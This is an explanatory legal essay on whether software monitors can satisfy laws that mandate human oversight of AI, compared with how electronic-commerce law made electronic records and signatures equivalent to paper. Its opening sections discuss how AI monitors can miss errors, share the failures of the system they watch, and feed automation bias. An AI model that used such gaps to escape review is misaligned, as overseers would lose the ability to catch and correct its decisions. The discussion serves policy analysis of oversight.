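# When automated oversight can legally substitute for mandated human oversight of AI

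## What human-oversight laws require and why substitution is in question

A human-oversight mandate is a legal duty to have a person monitor an automated system, review its decisions, make the decisions or be able to stop the system. More than forty government policies required a person to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions by the time Crootof, Kaminski and Price published *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Software now does a growing part of the monitoring, which raises the question of when, if ever, it can legally count as the required oversight.

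The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (June 2026) describes a large international bank that uses an AI agent (software that takes many steps on its own to pursue a goal) to propose new rules for detecting fraud. The agent draws on infrastructure that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. The bank's fraud analysts can read and approve every new rule before it takes effect because there are few of them. If the bank also let the agent block thousands of payments a day by itself, and a law required people to oversee those decisions, the analysts could not read them all. The bank might then propose a second AI system to check each decision and reverse the bad ones.

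That proposal treats three questions as one: whether software may help the human overseer, whether it may replace that person in individual cases while people set its limits, review its results and keep the power to switch it off, and whether it may replace the person altogether. Oversight is AI-assisted when software monitors, filters or alerts but a person still makes the oversight judgement. It is AI-run when software both makes the judgement and carries it out, and no person judges the individual case, whether or not people supervise the software.

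Using automation to help a human overseer is the least controversial option. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that "may be technologically supported". Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, as summarised by the law firm Rajah & Tann, people approve actions at significant checkpoints, the organisation audits whether those approvals work, and automated monitoring complements both. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists six common forms of human oversight in a non-binding consultation report of June 2026. One is "AI-in-the-loop", in which software raises alerts while people respond to them and stay in control.

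AI assistance can come to replace human oversight without anyone deciding that it should. Shankar, who responded to the consultation as an individual, pointed out that in several of its examples the alert that calls in a person comes from the system under oversight or from another AI. Suppose the bank's agent makes 10,000 decisions in a day, 100 of them wrong, and the monitoring software passes 300 to the analysts. If the software's false negative rate (the share of real problems that it misses) is 20 per cent, 80 of the wrong decisions reach the analysts and the other 20 are among the 9,700 that nobody reads, so even perfect analysts would miss them. The analysts' oversight of the 300 flagged decisions is AI-assisted, but unless they also sample the other 9,700, oversight of those is very close to AI-run, because the software alone judged that they needed no review.

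### In the loop and on the loop

Writers usually describe the human overseer's position as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", but they use both terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

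The test for telling these positions apart is whether a decision would still take effect without the person. An analyst who must approve each of the bank's blocks before it takes effect is in the loop. If each block instead takes effect after sixty seconds unless the analyst vetoes it, the analyst is on the loop, even if the workstation is the same. A person whose signature is required is in the loop, however routine signing has become. One person can also hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each lane change, and so is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for any driver to correct it, but the driver may adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, within the range the law allows.

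Baum and Laux also count that last kind of influence, which is exercised in advance, as on-the-loop oversight, along with watching in real time and reviewing logs afterwards. Of these, only real-time watching can change the decision at hand. Crootof and colleagues, by contrast, treat anyone involved in an individual algorithmic decision as in the loop, which seems to include an analyst who has only a veto.

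The causal version is more useful for the bank because it shows what a substitute would displace. If software takes over the gate, no person takes part in the decision, which breaks any rule that requires one, however good the software is. If software takes over the switch, a person can still hold another switch one level up. Whether that is enough depends on whether the law requires someone who can correct each decision or only someone who can correct the system. On Baum and Laux's reading, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", seems to require a gate, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on overseeing high-risk systems, requires a switch that works. They add that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without overseeing anything.

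### Why adding people may not be enough

The bank could hire more analysts, but with AI agents the problem is not only a shortage of staff. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader reads each action before it happens, she is doing the work herself and has no reason to keep the agent, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she learns about the neglected student or the leaked draft too late. The paper proposes moving most of the human work to before and after the agent acts. She sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must consult her, then revises them after inspecting the record. The trade body UK Finance (2025) raised the same conflict, calling human-in-the-loop requirements unclear for AI agents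 and arguably at odds with what agents are for.

Even where people can read every decision, they may not really check it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, comes from good experience as much as laziness. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement of January 2026, describes it as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the data protection supervisor of the EU institutions, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both veterans and novices. The briefing concludes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation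 should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when asked to supervise a machine that was installed because it does the job better. Her description is about right for a fraud analyst who has ten seconds to review an alert, though perhaps too strong for one who has an hour and a case file.

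Automation bias supports arguments both for and against substitution. It weakens the case for insisting on a person, since the real alternative to the bank's second AI system may be a bored analyst who approves nearly everything. Comparing the two therefore requires a baseline, the standard a substitute has to match, which could be human oversight as described in law or as people actually perform it. But an analyst who trusted the fraud agent too much can also trust its monitor too much, and a clean report from the monitor gives the analyst another reason not to look. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. An analyst who sees only the cases the software couldn't handle may, after a few years, be poor at handling those same cases.

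### Identity requirements and performance requirements

How much any of this helps the bank depends on how its mandate is worded. Two invented clauses show the difference.

- "An employee of the bank, being a natural person, shall review each blocked payment within one hour."
- "The bank shall ensure that it releases at least 99 per cent of wrongly blocked payments within one hour."

The clause about the employee is an identity requirement, which only a certain kind of actor can satisfy. The clause about the 99 per cent is a performance requirement, which the bank satisfies by reaching the stated result, whether a person or a machine does the work.

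Electronic-commerce law supplies a method for thinking about substitutes. Functional equivalence, which the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, built into its model laws, means identifying what a required form is for and accepting any other method that serves the same purposes. The method suits the performance clause well. The purpose is on the face of the text, and so is the measure, so the bank can run its second AI system on past cases, count the wrongful blocks it releases in time, and compare the figure with 99. (It would still have to find out which blocks were wrongful, which is no small job.)

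The same reasoning does not satisfy the identity clause, because even software that released every wrongly blocked payment within a second would not be a natural person. The bank would also have to argue that the legislature named a person merely as a means to an end, because only people could do the work at the time, and that the end is what counts. That may sometimes be historically true, but accepting the argument would require a court to disregard words in the statute, and a cautious court will leave that change to the legislature.

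The bank also cannot rely on electronic-commerce law for permission to replace an analyst with an automated monitor. That law lets electronic records replace paper ones, but it does not govern the oversight of AI. It offers only an imperfect analogy, because the bank wants to replace a person who exercises judgment, not the medium of a record.

Real mandates tend to mix requirements of identity and performance. The definition that Gaube and colleagues propose includes both, since it treats oversight as a human activity and judges its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) finds another mixture in the AI Act, whose oversight article it reads as requiring that a human be able to override the system, whether or not one is present. Regulators and clients alike would struggle to verify that ability from outside. A well-structured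 machine record can be evidence that a firm met its duty under the Act, according to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), but producing the record does not discharge the duty.

### What a human overseer is for

Whether automated oversight is functionally equivalent to human oversight depends on what the human is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who put a person in the loop rarely specify this. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, several of which one person may fill at once. Five purposes bear most directly on substitution: catching errors, stopping harm, taking responsibility, hearing the affected person, and slowing down grave decisions.

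Software has its best chance of replacing human overseers in catching errors, where the human standard is not always high. Crootof and colleagues recount an audit of a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. The audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those made with it. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of review, but a 44 per cent error rate is still a low standard for software to meet. Other corrections are harder to score. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions will adjust a risk estimate that assumes them, and people who correct an algorithm for bias often disagree about what bias is.

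To stop harm, the overseer steps in when the system fails, like a pilot who takes over from the autopilot. Software can intervene much faster than a person, but it can also fail for the same reason as the system it monitors. If the bank builds both on one model, a forged invoice that the agent accepts may get past the monitor too.

Responsibility does not pass to software, which cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of a paper by UK regulators, reports that none of them will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. Yet having a person work alongside the software does not settle who should answer for harm. Crootof and colleagues warn of the "liability sponge", an employee blamed for outcomes they had no real power to change. Baum and colleagues would hold whoever set the agent's limits answerable, even when that person was not at fault. If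 they are right, a named person can remain answerable while software judges individual cases, but not once the bank has removed people altogether.

The customer whose account the bank has frozen may also want to explain herself to someone and get reasons back. Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the claim that this requires a person. On the weaker version, a person matters because people supply context, give reasons and allow the customer to contest the outcome, so software that did all this could be a candidate to replace them. On the stronger version, being heard by a human is itself the form of respect the customer is owed, so the purpose itself requires a human and no substitute can qualify. There is little evidence on what people feel. One study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that legal decisions seemed less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them, but the source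 of the data influenced people far more.

When a law requires human oversight in order to slow decisions down, an automated monitor's speed is a disadvantage. For example, a regulator who wanted to curb high-frequency trading could require human approval of each trade because people are slow, and a monitor that cleared trades in a millisecond would defeat the rule's purpose. A compulsory waiting period could restore the delay without involving a person, but it would not make anyone think the decision over, which is presumably the purpose of the delay when the decision is serious.

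## How electronic records and signatures became legally equivalent to paper

Many statutes give a document legal force only if it is "written", "signed" or "original". Legislators had paper in mind when they chose those words, so companies that began trading by computer could not be sure that a court would enforce their orders. In the guide to its Model Law on Electronic Commerce, UNCITRAL (1999) called paper requirements the main obstacle to modern means of communication. Trading partners could settle most other questions about electronic trade by contract, but they could not waive a form that mandatory law required. Some treaties created the same difficulty, and UNCITRAL cites the New York Convention on arbitral awards and the UN convention on international sales as examples.

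### A telegram in court

Courts had faced a version of this problem since the telegraph. The statute of frauds, an old rule that survives in many common-law jurisdictions, requires certain contracts to be in writing. In *Howley v. Whipple* (1869), Judge Sargent of New Hampshire reasoned that a contract made by telegraph could satisfy this rule because each party authorises an operator to write on their behalf. He said it made no difference whether the operator's pen was an inch of steel or "a copper wire a thousand miles long".

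The party who relied on a telegram in that case still lost. The message appeared to be a reply from a man named Gould. Courts already accepted a letter received in reply to another as evidence against its apparent author, and the party wanted the same treatment for the telegram. Sargent refused because the operator at Northumberland had written out the delivered paper and knew only what another operator had signalled. To prove that Gould had sent the message, the party needed the paper Gould handed in or, if Gould had only spoken, testimony from everyone who passed the message on.

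The telegram could therefore replace the words on a page but not the handwriting, and whether it was good enough depended on which the court needed. The remark about the copper wire did not decide the case, and it relied on a human operator who put ink on paper on someone else's behalf, so it did not clearly cover two computers that exchanged orders without producing any paper.

### How the Model Law approached the problem

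UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in June 1996 as a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The drafters considered extending existing legal terms to cover new technology, as the sales convention does by counting telegrams and telexes as writing. But they wanted states to be able to adapt to new technology without abolishing their paper requirements or disturbing the legal concepts behind them. They instead chose functional equivalence, which UNCITRAL presented as a new approach, and began with the purposes that paper served.

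Paper lets everyone read the same text, keeps that text unaltered over time, gives each party a copy, allows a signature to authenticate the contents, and comes in a form that courts and public authorities accept. UNCITRAL thought electronic records could do all of this as securely as paper, and usually faster and more reliably, if they met certain technical and legal conditions. But it warned against holding electronic users to stricter standards than paper users. The baseline was therefore paper as people actually use it, including documents that are easy to alter or forge.

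The Model Law has separate articles for writing, signature and original, rather than a general rule that electronic messages are equal to paper. One reason is that a message does not necessarily do everything that paper can. The other is that legal requirements vary by document. A plain "writing" is the least demanding, and a "signed writing", a "signed original" and an "authenticated legal act" each add further requirements.

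Article 5, a rule against discrimination, forbids anyone to deny information legal effect, validity or enforceability solely because it is in electronic form. Because of the word "solely", a court may still reject an electronic contract that is forged or that lacks a signature the law requires. UNCITRAL cautions that Article 5 does not make any particular message valid. To show that an electronic message meets a paper requirement, a party has to turn to Articles 6 to 8.

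### Writing

UNCITRAL lists eleven reasons why national laws require writing. Five concern the text itself: everyone can read it, it stays unaltered as a permanent record, each party can hold a copy, it is easy to store in tangible form, and auditors or tax authorities can check it later. Three concern the parties' state of mind. Writing is tangible evidence that they meant to bind themselves, it makes them aware of the consequences, and it marks when the author's intention became final. The other three reasons are that writing can carry a signature, that courts and authorities accept it, and that some rights exist only once they are in writing.

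Article 6 requires very little of this. An electronic message counts as writing if the information in it is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". "Accessible" implies that someone can read and interpret the data, and that people should keep any software they need to do so. "Usable" covers processing by computers as well as reading by people. The drafters rejected "durability" and "non-alterability" as too harsh, and "readability" and "intelligibility" as too subjective.

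Article 6 sets a low standard because the legal standard for paper is also low. A writing can be a pencilled note that is easily altered, an undated and unsigned sheet with only a letterhead to suggest its author, or even a fraudulent document. Such papers may be poor evidence, but other rules deal with evidence, authorship and intention. If Article 6 had required an unalterable file, it would have held email to a stricter standard than paper.

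A form that makes people stop and think before they commit themselves can give them protection that an email sent in five seconds may not. UNCITRAL mentions this warning function but chose not to build Article 6 around it. Instead, the article lets each state exclude particular writing requirements, such as those meant to warn people of legal or factual risks, though UNCITRAL urges states in its guide to use this power sparingly.

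### Signatures and originals

A handwritten signature identifies a person, gives some certainty that they took part in the signing, and links them to the document's contents. Depending on the document, it may also show that they intend to be bound, claim authorship, or were in a certain place at a certain time. Signatures also vary in how secure they are. UNCITRAL notes that some countries accept a stamp, a perforation or even a printed letterhead as a signature on certain sales contracts, while other rules require both a handwritten signature and witnesses.

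The drafters could have defined an electronic counterpart for each of these levels, which would have told users exactly where they stood. They decided against it, because detailed standards might tie the law to the technology of the day. Article 7 instead keeps two functions and adds a condition about quality. An electronic method satisfies a signature requirement if:

- it identifies the person and indicates that person's approval of the information, and
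- it is as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose of the message, in the light of all the circumstances, including any relevant agreement.

One of those functions, showing approval of a document's content, turned out to be slightly wrong. A notary or witness signs a document without approving what it says. When UNCITRAL's member states negotiated a treaty on electronic contracts, adopted in 2005, they replaced "approval" with the person's "intention in respect of the information". UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), which contains the treaty and an explanatory note, gives this reason for the change. Experts had drawn up the 1996 list of functions with care, and signatures are one of the most familiar formalities in law, but the list still needed correction nine years later.

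Requirements for an original posed a more basic difficulty. If an original is the physical object on which the information was first recorded, the recipient of an electronic message only ever has a copy. Traders want originals of documents such as inspection reports and weight certificates because they need to know that nobody has changed them, and changes are harder to spot in a paper copy. Article 8 therefore accepts an electronic message as an original if there is reliable assurance that the information has stayed complete and unaltered since it was first generated in final form. If the law requires someone to present the document, it must also be possible to display the information to the person who is to see it.

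A document can still count as an original after necessary additions, such as a certificate attached at the end, or changes that arise in the normal course of transmission, storage or display. If the document was first created on paper, the assurance of integrity must cover the information from that point, not just from when it was scanned. Article 8 departs furthest from the ordinary meaning of the word it interprets, since it treats something that is physically a copy as an "original".

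### An emailed acceptance

Suppose a country has enacted the Model Law, and another of its statutes requires storage contracts to be in writing and signed. A warehouse emails Elena Marsh, a furniture shop owner, an offer to store furniture for a year at €900 a month. She replies, "I accept these terms. Elena Marsh."

The email easily satisfies Article 6 because both sides have a copy and can open it next year to read what she agreed to. The warehouse could alter its copy, but that affects the email's weight as evidence, not whether it is a writing. If she had accepted through an app that deletes each message a minute after someone reads it, the acceptance would probably fail Article 6, because nothing "usable for subsequent reference" would remain.

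Under Article 7, Elena Marsh's typed name and email address identify her, and the words "I accept" indicate her approval. The method must also be reliable enough for its purpose. Anyone can type "Elena Marsh", so the name alone proves little. UNCITRAL lists thirteen factors that a court may consider, followed by "any other relevant factor". They include the size and kind of the transaction, how often the parties deal with each other, trade custom, the value of the information, insurance against unauthorised messages, and the availability and cost of other ways to identify someone. If Marsh has made three earlier contracts with this warehouse from the same address, a typed name is very likely enough for €10,800 of storage. It might not be enough for a €2 million purchase from a stranger if the message came from an unfamiliar address.

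An agreement between the two to do business by email would help show reliability, although UNCITRAL says that it is not conclusive evidence. If the email satisfies both articles, Marsh can no longer object that the contract lacks writing or a signature, but she can still argue that the warehouse deceived her about the damp.

### Three ways of proving reliability

Under Article 7, reliability is decided case by case, usually by a court after a dispute has arisen. This lets the standard adapt to new technology and to transactions of any size. But nobody can be certain in advance that a method will pass, and a dishonest party can exploit the test. Suppose that Marsh finds a cheaper warehouse. She admits that she sent the email and meant it, but argues that a typed name is not reliable enough for a contract of this kind. If a court agreed, she would escape the contract even though nobody disputes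 that she made it.

The 2005 Convention, which came into force in 2013, closes that gap by adding a second test. A method suffices if it is as reliable as appropriate, or if someone proves that it actually identified the party and indicated their intention, "by itself or together with further evidence". Marsh's admission would prove this, and a record that she paid the first month's rent might too. UNCITRAL also kept the older reliability test, because without it some courts might have insisted on high-security devices even where the parties had agreed to something simpler.

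Proof in fact works well for signatures because a dispute usually concerns a single past signature. It would be much less useful to the bank in the previous section, which wants a second AI system to check its fraud agent's decisions. The bank could show that the system reversed a particular wrongful block, but this would be almost no evidence that it will reverse the next thousand. A continuing duty to oversee requires evidence of how well the method performs in general, which is closer to the standard in Article 7.

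European law offers a third way, which is to certify the method before anyone uses it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, distinguishes three grades of electronic signature. An ordinary signature is any electronic data that a person attaches to or logically associates with other data and uses to sign, which would include Marsh's typed name. An "advanced" signature must meet further conditions, including identifying the signatory and revealing any later change to the data. A "qualified" signature is an advanced signature made with an approved type of device and based on a certificate from a qualified provider. A public supervisory body grants the provider that status.

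Under Article 25 of the regulation, a qualified signature, meaning one that meets these conditions, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A warehouse that received one from Marsh would not have to argue about trade custom or past dealings. Article 25 also forbids courts to reject an electronic signature solely because it is electronic or not qualified. Marsh's typed name could therefore still count, but the warehouse would have to persuade the court to give it weight.

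Certification requires someone to decide in advance what a good method looks like, and that decision can become outdated. It also costs money, which is easier to justify for a mortgage than for a year's furniture storage. The European Union avoided the worst of these problems by keeping lower grades of signature available. Its regulation also does not affect national or sector-specific rules about the form a transaction must take.

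### The American rules

The United States did not favour particular signature technologies. Congress passed the ESIGN Act in June 2000. Under its central rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, nobody may deny a signature, contract or other record legal effect solely because it is electronic. This resembles Article 5 of the Model Law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a template for state law completed in 1999, contains the same core rule. Forty-seven states had adopted a version of UETA when FindLaw published *E-Signature Laws Click Into Action*, which describes an electronic signature as an "electronic sound, symbol, or process". A typed name qualifies if the person who typed it meant it as a signature.

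A state may displace ESIGN's general rule by enacting UETA in its standard form. It may also write its own rules if they are consistent with ESIGN and do not give greater legal status to a specific technology or technical specification. A state that copied the European qualified grade would probably violate that last condition, unless it confined the rule to its own purchasing, which the U.S. Code exempts.

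Apart from a list of excluded documents, ESIGN sets few conditions on electronic records. Where the law requires writing, a court may refuse an electronic record if the people entitled to keep it cannot retain and accurately reproduce it. Consumers receive more protection. If a law requires a company to give a consumer information in writing, the company may send it electronically only after the consumer consents in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that they can open the format. Each consumer thus carries out a small performance test of the format on their own equipment.

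If the company changes its technical requirements and creates a material risk that the consumer will no longer be able to open or keep the records, it must tell the consumer and let them withdraw consent without a fee. This rule is close to a reversion condition, which restores the original duty when a substitute stops performing well enough. But a change in technical requirements triggers this rule, rather than a measured failure, and each consumer chooses whether to go back to paper.

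### Bringing the rules together

By 2024 UNCITRAL had produced six texts on electronic commerce, which overlapped and sometimes disagreed. In May 2026 its secretariat published a draft that combines them (UNCITRAL, 2026). The draft still has no reliability test for writing, but it moves reliability into a general provision that covers signatures, originals and other functions. Under that provision, a method passes if it is as reliable as appropriate for those functions or if someone proves that it fulfilled them.

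The draft also borrows a form of advance approval from a 2022 model law. It applies to trust services, which provide assurance about some quality of electronic data, such as who signed it or when. If the authorities have designated a service as reliable, the law presumes that its method is reliable. Anyone may rebut this presumption with evidence that the method does not work, and a service without a designation may prove its reliability in another way. Companies therefore gain most of the certainty of the European approach, while courts can still examine what actually happened. A current proposal would similarly treat approved compliance software as evidence of compliance.

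None of this is law yet. UNCITRAL discussed the draft at its annual session, which ended on 10 July 2026 according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* reports that delegations supported further work on the draft. The secretariat had suggested that a working group take it up next. Several policy questions remain open, including how to reconcile the older rules on high-security signatures with the newer system of designation.

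### The method in steps

Taken together, these texts suggest a procedure that a legislature could follow for other requirements.

1. Find the existing legal requirement that stands in the way. There has to be one. UNCITRAL's 2022 rule on authenticating websites reads like a rule of functional equivalence, but UNCITRAL does not count it as one because no paper requirement lies behind it.
2. List what the traditional form does in practice, including effects that nobody wrote into the statute, such as making people pause.
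3. Choose the functions that this particular requirement must secure, and leave the others to other rules. For writing, the drafters reduced eleven reasons to a single criterion.
4. Express those functions as criteria that do not depend on a particular technology.
5. Decide how reliable a method must be, who judges it, and whether they do so before or after people use it.
6. Leave all other legal conditions in place, and exclude any requirement whose purpose the criteria would miss.

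The third step involves most of the judgement, because whoever chooses the functions largely determines whether a substitute will pass. Software that could replace a human overseer whose only job was to catch errors might fail if the legislature also wanted affected people to have a hearing. For electronic commerce, diplomats and experts proposed the functions and national legislatures enacted them. Private parties generally cannot change the result by agreement, because rules of form often serve public policy.

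### Replacing the medium and replacing the person

When Marsh accepted the warehouse's offer, she read it, decided and typed her name. The email replaced the paper and pen, but she still did the signing. Article 7 depends on this because the signature method's two functions are to identify a person and to show that person's approval. UNCITRAL says its functional equivalence rules concern "offline" phenomena, mainly the form and possession of documents. The rules on form assure qualities of information, such as its origin and integrity, and presuppose an identifiable person or time. They do not test whether someone else could do that person's job.

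European and American statutes both allow electronic signatures, but neither removes a requirement that a person sign. Under eIDAS, only a natural person can be a signatory. A company can create an electronic seal, which vouches for a document's origin and integrity but does not legally count as a signature. In the United States, a notary may notarise a document electronically, but the person authorised to perform the act must still sign electronically. ESIGN also leaves other legal duties unchanged, except requirements that a record be written, signed or on paper. If a statute requires a licensed doctor to sign a certificate, ESIGN may let her sign it on a tablet, but it does not let the hospital have software sign in her place.

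Electronic-commerce law sometimes lets software act with no person involved, which at first looks like the precedent the bank needs. Suppose Marsh's shop uses purchasing software that accepts the warehouse's offer while she is asleep. Under Article 12 of the 2005 Convention, nobody could treat the contract as invalid solely because no natural person reviewed the software's actions. The U.S. Code has a similar rule for "electronic agents", provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes the action to whoever uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not prevent this.

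These rules remove an objection to a contract, but they do not fulfill a duty to have someone review it. Ordinary contract law does not usually require a person to look at each acceptance before it binds, so the rules did not need to provide a substitute for human review. The guide to the 1996 Model Law also treats an automatic message as coming from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates, and UNCITRAL warns against reading the law as giving a computer rights and obligations.

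The 2026 draft is even clearer that human-oversight mandates would still apply. It preserves any law on the "design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems", which seems to describe most AI legislation. Suppose such a law required a named employee to approve every purchase over €10,000. If the shop's software made such a purchase without that approval, the warehouse could probably still hold the shop to the contract, but the shop would have broken the AI law.

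## Why wills, witnessing and urgent notices were left out

Elena Marsh could contract for a year's furniture storage by typing her name in an email, but under English law she could not leave her shop to her nephew that way. Legislatures that accepted electronic contracts often still required paper or someone's physical presence for a few other acts. Better technology has since removed the reason for some of these exceptions, but not all.

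### What a formality does

Lon Fuller's *Consideration and Form* (1941) distinguishes three functions of legal formalities: evidentiary, cautionary and channelling. A will serves all three. The signed paper is evidence that settles most arguments about who Marsh wanted to have the shop. The requirement to find two witnesses and sign in front of them encourages caution, because it is hard to meet in a moment of anger with her daughter.

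Channelling means marking an act as a recognised kind of legal act. If Marsh writes to her nephew, "I'd like you to have the shop one day", a court cannot easily tell whether she is making a will, promising a gift or thinking aloud. Using the form of a will would leave little doubt that she is making one.

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, adds protection against fraud and undue influence to the functions of formal requirements for wills. UNCITRAL's rule on electronic writing secured little more than the evidentiary function, and left it to states to exclude any document that needed more.

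### The American exclusions

Section 103 of ESIGN contains nine such exclusions. Congress did not record why it excluded wills, so readers have to infer its reasons from the documents themselves and from the Commerce Department's 2003 review, *Electronic signatures*.

| Excluded documents | What an electronic version might lose |
|---|---|
| Wills and testamentary trusts | Evidence, caution, protection |
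| Adoption, divorce and other family matters | Caution, privacy |
| Most documents under the Uniform Commercial Code, except sales and leases | For some, a single paper that only one person can hold |
| Court orders, notices and filings | Proof of authenticity, a standard form |
| Notices cutting off water, heat or power | Arrival in time |
| Default, foreclosure and eviction notices for a main home | Arrival in time |
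| Notices cancelling health or life insurance | Arrival in time |
| Recalls of dangerous products | Arrival in time |
| Papers that travel with hazardous materials | Being at hand where the goods are |

An exclusion does not ban the electronic form. It withdraws ESIGN's protection and leaves the matter to other law, usually that of a state.

Only one person, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, sent the department a comment on wills. He pointed out that the parties to a contract have agreed on a way of signing, whereas a will has only one party. By the time anyone questions the signature, the signer is dead and the software needed to verify it may no longer exist. He wanted a system for authenticating signatures that would still work after the signer's death.

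Fuller's functions do not explain the exclusions for urgent notices. A warning that the heating will go off is useful only if it arrives while the customer can still pay. If a company emails 10,000 such warnings and 2 per cent land in spam folders, 200 households lose their heating without notice. The same failure in an advertising campaign would harm nobody. Many households also could not receive email at home in 2001, when only about half of American homes had an internet connection.

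The review recommended keeping all nine exclusions, with two changes. Utilities could email cut-off notices to customers who had chosen electronic billing, and ESIGN would cover letters of credit and certain commercial notices. Congress has adopted neither change.

Federal agencies can also lift an exclusion within their own field. An agency must invite public comment and then publish a finding that the exclusion is no longer necessary to protect consumers and that ending it will not increase the material risk of harm to them. This reverses ESIGN's usual burden, since the agency has to show that the electronic version is safe before the law protects it.

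### A witness on a screen

In England and Wales, a person who signs a deed, a formal document used to transfer land among other things, needs a witness. In its report *Electronic execution of documents* (2019), the Law Commission concluded that people could sign deeds electronically, but that the witness had to be physically present even if both people signed on a device. The witness can later testify that the person signed, and may notice if someone is pressuring them to do so.

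The Commission had provisionally proposed witnessing by video. Most of the people it consulted agreed, although Freshfields' *England's Law Commission reports on e-signatures but deeds are here to stay* mentions their concerns about fraud and practicality. The obstacle was legal uncertainty. In a passage that infolaw quotes, the Commission doubted that parties could rely on a witness watching on a screen, given the statute's restrictive wording and the policy questions involved. It recommended an industry working group, which the government agreed to set up.

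The pandemic soon made the same question urgent for wills. Under the Wills Act 1837, Marsh must sign, or acknowledge her signature, in the presence of two witnesses at the same time. Each witness must then sign, or acknowledge a signature, in her presence. Neither a witness nor a witness's spouse can inherit under the will, so during lockdown the relatives at home were usually unsuitable as witnesses. Lawyers relied on a 1781 case that allowed witnesses to watch through a window.

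In September 2020 ministers changed the Act by order. Brook (2021) explains in *Why video witnessing of wills could sound the death-knell for formalities* that the order widened "presence" to include videoconference for wills made between 31 January 2020 and 31 January 2022. Ministers later extended the period to January 2024 and then let it lapse. The order changed little else. Everyone still had to sign the same document, so it had to be sent from one person to the next. If Marsh was too ill to sign and asked someone to do it for her, that person had to be in the room with her. Brook considers this restriction sensible because signing on someone's behalf is open to fraud.

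Professional bodies advised people to record the video calls used to witness wills. Brook points out that a recording could invalidate the will it was meant to support. Courts presume that a will was properly signed and witnessed if it looks that way, and only strong evidence overturns the presumption. A recording in which the picture freezes during the signing could be such evidence. The same kind of mistake may happen when people sign around a kitchen table, but it is rarely recorded. Unless a comparison allows for this, a well-recorded substitute will look worse than an unrecorded human practice merely because its failures are visible.

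The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) goes further than the order did. It recommends that electronic wills be valid if they meet every requirement for a paper will and also use a "reliable system". The system must link each signature to the signer at the time of signing, distinguish the will from any copies, and prevent anyone from altering or destroying it without the authority of the testator, the person whose will it is. Witnesses to an electronic will, and anyone signing on the testator's behalf, could attend by video.

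This test is stricter than the one for paper wills, although UNCITRAL had warned against holding electronic commerce to a stricter standard than paper. The Commission's reason is that a court may examine a will decades after it was signed, when the person who made it can no longer explain what happened. Forgery is also not unusual, and the forger is most often a relative, friend or carer. Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, notes that a typed name would not pass the test, and that the Commission thinks storage on a home computer should not be enough to prove which file is the will. He concludes that the Commission has specified infrastructure that does not yet exist.

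The Commission also wants courts to be able to excuse a failure to follow the formalities. In *Re Groffman*, which Brook discusses, the judge was "perfectly satisfied" that the dead man had intended the document to be his will, but had to reject it because the two witnesses had not been present together. Under the proposed power, a court could give effect to any record, even a video, that showed the person's clear and settled intentions. Brook describes such a power as treating formalities as a means to an end.

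None of these recommendations is law yet. The government told the House of Commons in June 2026 that it would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). Rose reported on 25 November 2026 that the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, had described the work as "actively progressing" but that the formal response was still to come (*Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, 2026). For now, Marsh needs a paper will and two physically present witnesses, and a deed also needs a physically present witness.

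### A document that only one person can hold

Bills of lading were also hard to replace until lawmakers found a substitute for possession of the paper. A carrier issues a bill of lading when it takes goods aboard a ship, and whoever holds the bill can claim the goods at the port. If Marsh buys 200 chairs from a factory in Vietnam, the factory can keep the bill until she pays. She can then sell the chairs while they are still at sea by endorsing the bill and handing it over.

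This works because only one person can hold the paper at a time. A PDF would not work, since the seller could email it to Marsh and three other buyers, and each would have a perfect copy. Rules that accept electronic writing and signatures do not solve this, because every copy would be legible and signed.

UNCITRAL's 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records replaced possession with exclusive control. A reliable method must identify the one record that carries the right to the goods, preserve its integrity, and establish who has exclusive control of it. A copy of the file gives its holder no claim to the goods.

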